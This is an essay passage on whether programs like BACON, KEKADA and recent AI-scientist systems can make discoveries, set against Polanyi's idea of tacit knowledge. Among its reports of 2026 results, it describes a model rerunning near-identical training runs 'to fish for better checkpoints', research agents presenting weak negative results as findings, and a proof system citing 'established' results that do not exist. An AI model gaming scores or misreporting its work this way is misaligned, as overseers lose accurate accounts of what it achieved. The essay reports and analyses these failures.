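BACON.4 could also handle columns that contain names, such as "water" and "mercury", which is how it found Black's law. Equal weights of water at 80 and 20 degrees settle at 50 degrees when mixed. If the hot liquid is mercury, they settle at about 22. Such results had puzzled chemists for some thirty years, partly because they expected a heavy liquid to have more effect on the final temperature. Around 1760 Black gave each substance its own number, the *specific heat*, and used it to weight the average of the temperatures.

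BACON first finds the rule for water. The rule fails when mercury replaces the water, so the program assigns mercury a number that makes the rule work again. It then uses the same number in other experiments with mercury. If the number keeps working, the program has found a property of mercury, not just a correction for one result.

In another example from Simon and colleagues, an experimenter connects two blocks at a time with a spring and measures how fast each accelerates. Recording the ratio of accelerations for every pair of n blocks takes about n² numbers, but giving each block its own number, which physicists call its mass, takes only n.

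Darden (1997), in *Recent Work in Computational Scientific Discovery*, considered this the most creative of BACON's abilities because it goes beyond fitting curves. Alai, in *A.I., Scientific Discovery and Realism* (2004), was less impressed and compared the new properties to the "dormitive virtue" that supposedly explains why opium sends people to sleep. The program has no theory of what specific heat is, but Black had little theory of it either. Unlike the dormitive virtue, a specific heat can be used to predict what will happen in new mixtures.

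### Who prepared the data?

Several critics complained that people had done the hard part before the program started. The law of refraction states that when a light ray passes from one substance into another, the sines of its angles have a constant ratio. BACON.4 received those sines, and the programmers admitted that "we simply told the system to examine the sines". The table that Heeffer reproduces contains sines as large as 1.273, which nobody can have measured because no angle has a sine above 1.

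A program like BACON might have found the wrong law from the data that scientists actually had. Ptolemy gave refracted angles of 8, 15.5, 22.5 and 29 degrees for light entering water at 10, 20, 30 and 40 degrees. Each step between the refracted angles is half a degree smaller than the last, and a quadratic formula fits his whole table exactly. Kepler, who used a medieval version of the table, noticed that the steps were too regular and concluded that its author had adjusted the measurements. BACON could allow for small errors, but it had no rule for treating a perfect pattern as a sign of altered data.

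STAHL, a companion program that infers what substances consist of, illustrates the problem. Many eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. When the programmers listed phlogiston among the products of burning charcoal, STAHL concluded that charcoal contains phlogiston. When they described reactions in terms of oxygen, it gave the modern answer. Alai says, fairly, that STAHL applied these theories and did not discover them.

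This is Polanyi's objection, since someone who supplies a table with the right two columns has already seen the problem and picked out the facts that matter. The group could reply that Kepler did not start from nothing either, since he had Copernicus's arrangement of the planets and the measurements of the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe. They also never said that BACON did all of science, and guessed that finding laws in data takes up 1 to 10 per cent of a scientist's time. But if discovery as a whole is ordinary problem solving, other programs should be able to do the rest.

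### KEKADA and the choice of experiments

Deepak Kulkarni and Simon attempted part of the rest with KEKADA, a program based on the work of the biochemist Hans Krebs, who discovered in 1932 how the liver makes urea. As Kulkarni and Simon (1990) explain in *Experimentation in Machine Discovery*, the program starts with a surprising result, generates hypotheses about it, picks one and proposes experiments to test it. Before each experiment it sets limits for the result, such as a urea formation rate between 2 and 10 units. A person then types in what happened. If the rate is 20, the program drops its current work and investigates the new surprise.

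To investigate an unexpected result, KEKADA can try to make the effect bigger, leave out the ingredients one at a time, test each stage of a process separately, or check whether related substances behave the same way. After receiving the unexpected result that ornithine, an amino acid, produces ammonia in kidney tissue, it tried other amino acids and concluded that the effect was general.

KEKADA follows up every result that falls outside its limits, which risks the wild goose chases Polanyi had warned about. Kulkarni and Simon call this strategy counterintuitive but report that it worked well in the fields they examined. However, they took their problems from the history of science, which mostly records surprises that led to discoveries. They also said that KEKADA, as it stood, would not make a good experimental scientist.

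Downes complained that KEKADA represents a single mind, even though Krebs's assistant Kurt Henseleit did much of the laboratory work and took the notes. Notebooks also do not reliably record thoughts. The physicist Robert Millikan filled his with columns of figures and remarks like "beautiful, publish this". Downes accepts that a program could in principle model two people working together. Polanyi also saw science as the work of a community, but Downes's objection comes from the sociology of science and does not depend on the idea that some knowledge cannot be stated.

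### Kepler in the statistics department

Turner doubted that a search procedure can explain a discovery, even when the search succeeds. He borrowed a story from the statistician David Freedman, in which the Emperor Rudolph II invites modern statisticians to set up a department in Prague in 1600. Kepler, despairing of circular orbits, enrols and learns least squares, which finds the curve with the smallest total of squared errors. He fits the best circle to the orbit of Mars, adds a special variable for the one observation that does not fit, and publishes, and astronomy goes no further. Turner thought something similar had nearly happened in genetics. Karl Pearson, a founder of modern statistics, was content to describe heredity by correlations and reportedly never accepted Mendel's theory.

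The philosopher Clark Glymour replied that Newton's physics would have rescued the astronomers, because the law of gravitation implies elliptical orbits. Turner took this as confirmation, because Newton's physics comes from outside the search procedure. To explain why real scientists avoid dead ends, a program would also have to include the assumptions they bring from elsewhere.

Kepler rejected a circular orbit for Mars without the help of Newton's theory. The orbit missed some of Tycho's positions by eight minutes of arc, about a quarter of the moon's width, and Kepler trusted Tycho's measurements. BACON also has a limit on how large a misfit it will ignore, but a person sets that limit.

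Turner calls the missing assumptions tacit, but he means only that nobody has yet written them into the program, and he leaves open whether anyone could. His objection therefore resembles Polanyi's but is weaker, and programmers can try to answer it one assumption at a time. For example, they could write Kepler's trust in Tycho into a program as a margin of error.

Turner's other argument concerns the slave boy in Plato's *Meno*. Socrates asks the boy how long the sides of a square must be to double the area of a given square. The boy says twice as long, which would quadruple the area. Socrates leads him through some sums that expose the mistake, and then to the right answer, the diagonal of the original square. Socrates concludes that the boy had the knowledge in him all along.

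One could write a program in which the boy can only add, multiply and notice contradictions, and Socrates teaches him to combine these skills. One could also write a program in which the boy has all the necessary geometry in memory but cannot use it until Socrates unblocks it. Both programs would give the boy's answers, so we cannot tell from the answers which program describes his thinking. Likewise, BACON's rediscovery of Kepler's third law does not show that Kepler reasoned as BACON does.

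This is a serious problem for the claim that BACON explains how Kepler thought. Experiments like Qin and Simon's can rule out some programs, but Turner doubted that results from simple tasks would apply to reasoning as complex as Kepler's. The modest claim still holds, because a single working program is enough to show that something is possible. The argument also counts against Polanyi, though it is not his. He would presumably say that the boy accepts Socrates's method because he had dimly foreseen it, but that is only one more account that fits the same answers.

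### Motivation and the search for problems

In 1988 the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi objected that such programs lack the motivation that leads people to find problems. He had seen how much this matters in a study of artists, described in the MIT Press Reader's *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity*. Some of the artists treated a drawing task as a problem to solve, while others spent much of their time working out what the problem was. Simon replied, and Csikszentmihalyi wrote a rejoinder, which *The Systems Model of Creativity* (2014) includes as "Solving a Problem is Not Finding a New One".

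Simon's theory gave motivation a role. In 1983 he, Bradshaw and Langley described creative people as unusually persistent with vague problems, but said that they think in the same way as everyone else. On this view, motivation explains why Kepler kept working for seventeen years but not what he did on any particular day.

Csikszentmihalyi's objection is close to Polanyi's idea of heuristic passion, but Polanyi thought passion also guided the guesses, so removing it would impair the reasoning.

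Douglas Lenat's AM, a 1970s program that Langley and Zytkow describe, provides some evidence against Polanyi here. AM started with about 100 basic concepts, such as sets and equality. It combined and altered them to make new ones, and used further rules to choose which to explore. It arrived at the prime numbers, and at the theorem that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way, though nobody had given it these goals. AM's rules therefore served part of the function that Polanyi assigned to passion, but Lenat had written them, and they reflected his own sense of what is interesting in mathematics.

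### Did the programs discover anything?

The philosopher Donald Gillies objected that finding an already known law is not a discovery. Alai agreed and added that Simon's programs never found a theory, old or new. One version of BACON calculated numbers that chemists recognise as atomic weights, but it had no concept of an atom.

This complaint resembles Polanyi's, but his definition of discovery excludes anything found by rule, whereas Alai and Gillies set a test that a program could pass. A rediscovery is evidence that simple rules are sufficient, provided that nobody has built the answer into the rules or the data. It is hard to be sure of this when the programmers already knew the answer. Having a program solve a problem that nobody has solved before removes this doubt.

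Other researchers were already giving programs such problems. In 1991 the program GOLEM found new rules for predicting part of a protein's folded structure from its sequence of amino acids. Gillies called these rules new laws of nature, but Alai replied that they were narrow generalisations, wrong about a fifth of the time. A few years later Raúl Valdés-Pérez's program MECHEM searched systematically through the possible steps of chemical reactions, within limits that people set. According to Darden, it found pathways that chemists had missed. It did so by searching more thoroughly than the chemists had, using the kind of exhaustive survey that Polanyi had called dull.

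## AI scientists and the argument from tacit knowledge, 2024–2026

BACON and KEKADA followed rules of thumb that their programmers had written down. Since about 2024, researchers have been building AI scientists, systems that carry out much or all of a research project with little human direction. Most rely on large language models, networks with billions of numerical settings called weights. Training adjusts these weights until the network is good at continuing text and solving practice problems. A machine can now rank one idea above another even though nobody has stated what makes an idea promising. This possibility hardly came up between Polanyi and Simon.

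### Proofs that a computer can check

In his 1976 reply to Polanyi, Simon asked for a generator and a test. Mathematicians now have an exact test in Lean, a programming language in which a proof is a piece of code and a compiler checks every step. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system that pairs Lean with a language model. A mathematician enters a theorem with "sorry", a temporary placeholder that Lean allows, where the proof should be. The model replaces it with a sketch, often splitting the theorem into smaller claims, each with its own "sorry". Lean reports any errors, and the model tries again. If an attempt fails, the model adds a note on what it learned, and the next attempt starts from there. The proof is finished when Lean accepts it with no "sorry" left.

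The most elaborate version can pass the smaller claims to AlphaProof, an older DeepMind program that learned to prove theorems by practising in Lean. This version also keeps a collection of unfinished sketches. Lean cannot distinguish a nearly finished proof from a hopeless one, so a cheaper language model ranks the sketches by plausibility, clarity and novelty, and the system uses the rankings to choose which to develop. The rankings have the same function as Polanyi's slope of coherence, since they direct the search before there is a proof to check.

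DeepMind ran this version on 353 open problems from a catalogue of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators. It solved nine, at a few hundred dollars each, including two that had been open for 56 years. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences.

One of the nine problems concerns two lists: the numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9, …) and the numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16, …). The problem is whether the sums of a number from each list make up at least some fixed fraction of the numbers up to N, however large N gets. The sums have gaps where a power of 3 is close to a power of 4, as with 3⁵ = 243 and 4⁴ = 256. The largest number below 243 on the first list is 121, and the largest below 256 on the second is 85, so no sum lies strictly between 206 and 243. The system proved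 that such near-coincidences thin out the sums so much that no fixed fraction holds for every N. When AlphaProof could not prove the central claim, the model wrote that the claim was "too monolithic" and used a heuristic Simon would have recognised, splitting the claim into three parts, which AlphaProof then proved.

The team later ran a basic version, without AlphaProof or the rankings, on the same nine problems. It solved them all, though the hardest cost more. The rankings therefore saved money on these problems but were not needed to solve them. The team chose the nine because the full system had already solved them, so the comparison cannot show how the two versions differ on other problems.

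The system's failures show how much it relied on Lean to catch errors. Its proofs often rested on one unproved claim that only reworded the problem, and it cited "established" results that do not exist. Lean rejected these proofs. But Lean checks a proof only against the statement it is given, and the system first solved two of the Erdős problems under an unintended reading of "density". People had to correct the statements before it solved the intended problems.

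Some questions also need rewording before they can be tested. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a set of 68 conjectures in Lean, includes the question of how many colours are needed to paint the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7. Because a statement in Lean can only be proved or disproved, the question became three conjectures, one for each number. This work takes skill, but some of it can be automated, since a program translated 18 of the 68 conjectures into Lean.

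### Where the experts expected 2

An n-by-n matrix is a square grid of numbers, and the schoolbook method of multiplying two of them takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Splitting larger matrices into blocks and applying his method recursively reduces the total to about n^2.81, because log₂ 7 is about 2.81. Later work lowered the exponent to about 2.37. It cannot go below 2, because the answer has n² entries, and many experts expected the true value to be 2.

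OpenAI proved in 2026 that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4. In October it published a method that reaches this exponent, and on 24 November a proof that no method can do better, which Maier (2026) describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. OpenAI also released a version of the proof in Lean. An outside group, Go Check Yourself, reports in *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) that it rebuilt this version independently and that two separate checking programs accepted it. With an exponent of 9/4, doubling the size of two very large matrices multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 4 for an exponent of 2.

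The result poses a difficulty for Polanyi, who had cited the Copernicans' correct conviction, before Newton, as evidence of foreknowledge. By the same reasoning, a shared conviction that turns out wrong should count against foreknowledge. The experts could also state reasons for their conviction. In 2005 Henry Cohn and colleagues had offered two conjectures, either of which would have implied an exponent of 2.

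Polanyi could answer that he always called such intimations fallible, and that the experts rightly sensed that much faster methods could be found, since they kept finding them for decades. That is a fair defence of their choice of problem, but it gives no reason to trust their sense of what the answer would look like.

People also chose the problem for the machine. According to *矩阵乘法难题被AI破解？* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, the proof came from an unreleased OpenAI model that had received about 4,000 open research questions. The resulting collection has 730 manuscripts in 375 series, and each selected result took about three hours of computation on average. Polanyi thought a scientist had to choose problems well because a wrong choice could waste years, but nobody needs much skill in choosing which question to try first when results come this quickly.

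### Research without an exact test

The results are much worse when nobody can write down what would count as a solution. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished machine learning papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agents' papers as if they were reviewing for a conference. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, and rejected both.

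The two agents did all the engineering unaided, and their first ideas closely resembled those of the human authors. They then tested the ideas on small or artificial datasets, abandoned them, and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with over half their budget for model use unspent. A scientist with the heuristic passion Polanyi described would have behaved differently, but a better grasp of time and money might also have changed how the agents behaved.

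The agents also had other AI systems review their drafts. In dozens of rounds, these reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the faults that the human authors later found. The agents responded by adding caveats. They had the two things Simon requires for a well-posed problem, a fairly good test and a generator of candidates, but these do not make a problem solvable, and the agents could not produce a draft that passed.

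Kirgis and colleagues could not measure how often agents fail, because they had only two papers and their graders knew that they were reading AI work and had their own approach to the question. But a repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol showed nearly all the same faults. Trehan and Chopra's *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) describes another small trial, in which a group of AI agents attempted four machine-learning papers. Three attempts failed, and a conference that required AI first authors accepted the fourth.

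*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye 2026) reports a test by the research group Epoch AI in which two models had to invent a better way of training a language model after its initial training on text. The task had a score, so the difficulty lay in the invention. The models' results were compared with those of a recent human method, which neither had seen, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain (35 per cent before a correction for slower training), apparently by copying older methods. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 found nothing that improved performance. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

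Newer models whose training data probably described the human method still did not match it, and neither did Fable 5 when Epoch supplied the paper. This makes the first result harder to interpret. If a model cannot get a method to work even with a description of it, its failure to invent the method may have little to do with a poor sense of which ideas are promising.

In November 2026, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two strongest available, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on tasks from its own work. Another report that month, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), summarises a study that the evaluation organisation METR conducted from inside Anthropic. METR found that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and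 October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing research probably accounts for most of the increase. These findings can both be true, because a system that runs experiments quickly lets people test more of their own ideas, even if the system's own ideas are poor.

### Learning a judgement that nobody can state

In 2025 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested whether language models can tell good research ideas from bad ones. They gave the models pairs of ideas from published papers and asked which had performed better in experiments. Without further training, the models did no better than chance. After the team trained one model on 6,000 pairs with known outcomes and let it search earlier papers, it was right 77 per cent of the time. On a set of pairs about language processing, it scored 64 per cent, while human experts scored 49 per cent.

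The model learned from examples, without being given rules for what makes an idea work. Polanyi thought apprentices learn from a master in the same way. But the model's task was to choose between two ideas that researchers had already found worth trying, which is much easier than deciding what to work on for the next ten years.

Chenglei Si and colleagues found in 2025 that even experts have trouble judging research ideas from written proposals. They had 43 researchers each spend over 100 hours carrying out an assigned idea, which came from either a language model or another researcher. Experts who saw only the proposals had rated the models' ideas more highly, but the ratings of these ideas fell further after they were carried out, and the advantage disappeared.

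Chuma and colleagues conclude that Simon was half right. He was right that a generator and a test are enough to produce solutions nobody had found. But he also thought that heuristics people can state would guide the search, and in the strongest systems learned weights guide it instead. A network that plays Go learns from millions of positions which moves look promising, but this training doesn't produce a statement of why they are good. In their view, the tacit part of discovery is now in the network.

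This seems right about heuristics, but it supports Polanyi less than it appears to. The network's weights are numbers, and a clerk with enough time could carry out every step of its calculation by following written instructions. Polanyi had argued that explicit operations could not replace tacit knowing, but a network shows that they can do at least some of the same work, even when no one, including its builders, can summarise them as rules of thumb. Some of the guidance is also in words, as when AlphaProof Nexus split up a claim that its written output had described as too monolithic, although a model's written reasons may not be the real causes of its choices.

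Chuma and colleagues also mention an argument by the philosopher Céline Budding that language models can have tacit knowledge in the precise sense of internal structure that affects their behavior without being stated. Tacit knowledge in this sense does not require consciousness or the personal commitment that Polanyi considered essential. Their remedy is to have language models propose ideas, a special computer memory record how each was reached, and people decide which to keep. Two of the four work for Shuhari System, which sells a version of the memory. Their case for the remedy depends on the product, though their reading of Simon does not, and the remedy needs to be tested by someone with no financial interest in it.

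### Talk, craft and failure

A neural network can learn unstated knowledge only from the examples it receives. The sociologist Harry Collins holds that much of what scientists know is *collective tacit knowledge*, which a community holds and people acquire by taking part in it. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) argue that scientists form this knowledge largely by talking in small expert groups, and that language models have no access to those conversations.

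Their main case comes from a 2014 study by Collins. He sent some gravitational-wave physicists a paper in which a physics professor argued that the standard detectors, which send light through a vacuum, could not work. One physicist called it "professionally done", with clear figures and well-explained equations, but none of them followed it up. They had never heard of the author or the journal, the author had achieved little, the journal's writers mostly cited one another, and the style seemed wrong. The paper also read like a typical attack on relativity, a subject they considered closed. Collins added that the physicists' training had taught them which assumptions and journals to take seriously.

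Most of these reasons are not secret. A program can look up an author's record and count how often a journal cites itself. Collins and Thorne reply that it is hard to know how much self-citation is too much. That is a problem for a rule written in advance, but a network can learn how much experts accept if it has enough examples of papers they took up or ignored. Collins and Thorne also count emails and text messages between colleagues as part of the conversation, so a model could read some of it if the scientists allowed it. The physicists' judgement at the start of a new field would be harder to learn because there are few examples.

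Collins and Thorne's second line of evidence is the Monty Hall problem. A contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant does better to switch. In 2023 ChatGPT failed on an altered version by Colin Fraser, known as the "Dumb Monty Hall problem". About a year later language models got it right. Collins and Thorne attribute this not to better reasoning but to people having written about the puzzle in the meantime, or to developers having corrected the answer by hand. They then invented a new version and gave it to a panel of language models and a panel of people. The two panels' answers were "starkly different", but they expect the models to catch up in the same way.

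The experiment shows that a familiar answer can lead a model to overlook a small change in the question. For example, the usual advice to switch doors makes no sense if the doors are made of glass. But as an argument about where the intelligence lies, the experiment is flawed because it holds failures against the models while attributing successes to changes in what people have written. Previously unsolved problems are a better test. Nobody had written a proof that the matrix exponent is 9/4, and most expert writing pointed towards a different answer.

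Collins and Thorne can reply that they accept computer contributions in fields with so little disagreement that progress means solving set puzzles. Matrix multiplication fits this description, because everyone agreed on the question and the standard of proof. But they also say that work in such fields needs only time and resources, not creativity, which is hard to reconcile with recent mathematics. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a general-purpose AI system that settled a long-standing open problem with a surprising construction that experts had missed. The mathematician Timothy Gowers judged the result worthy of the strongest journals.

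Georgescu and Narayanamurti, in *Can AI Make Scientific Breakthroughs?*, are more worried about what scientists never write down. They picture knowledge as an iceberg, with published papers at the tip, lab notebooks and technical reports just under the water, and below those the craft people carry in their heads. Even the published papers are only partly accessible. About 35 per cent of the publications in one large database are free to read, and agreements between publishers and AI companies raise the available share to just under half. Papers also leave out most of what went wrong. One scientist told Collins that an article is always enough to show that you have done something but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Fable 5's failure despite having Epoch's paper fits this remark well.

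They treat mathematics as an apparent exception because it is so thoroughly documented. That would explain the successes there, but machine learning is a problem for their account. Its researchers publish a lot of code and data, and an agent can run experiments entirely on a computer. If missing records were the main obstacle, Kirgis and colleagues should have seen much better work from their agents. The agents also had plenty of their own failures to learn from but made little use of them.

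Machines also don't always need records of human failures. AlphaProof Nexus makes thousands of mistakes and uses Lean's error messages to improve its attempts. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that three recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2, improved substantially over ten plays of a board game, which earlier models had not done. But games and proof checkers give quick feedback, whereas a failed experiment in a biology laboratory may take months and leave it unclear whether the idea or the pipetting was at fault. Georgescu and Narayanamurti suggest that AI could collect failures from electronic notebooks and that robots could learn by practising in the lab. Their suggestions imply that most of the missing knowledge is hard to obtain, and that only some of it may be impossible to put into words.

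### After the solution

In July 2026 someone using a Fable model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. The conjecture held that if a transformation built from polynomials has a Jacobian determinant that is a nonzero constant, another such transformation always reverses it. A short calculation confirms the counterexample, but the mathematician Terence Tao said that, presented this way, it looks like a "massive miracle". He wrote what he called a digestion of it to work out for himself why it succeeds.

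Chuma and colleagues report that Tao sees a wider pattern in which AI-solved problems often prompt few of the talks, seminars, workshops and collaborations that normally follow a solution, and draw few new people into the field. The person who prompted the model may be unable to answer questions about the proof or give a talk on it, and mathematicians keep promising directions to themselves for fear that someone with a model will get there first. Chuma and colleagues call such results "rootless", because no human holds the unstated understanding that would let others teach or extend them.

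Incentives explain part of the pattern more simply, since fear of being beaten to a result would discourage people from sharing ideas even if everyone understood the proof perfectly. Follow-up work also happens. Tsoukalas and colleagues note that other researchers have extended an optimisation result that their system proved, and Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, mentions independent work by Rafael Pass after OpenAI's October result. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems*, mathematicians who used the system said that even its failed attempts had deepened their understanding, because a sketch in Lean showed them exactly which steps were still missing. Those mathematicians were already working on the problems and had a reason to read the sketches.
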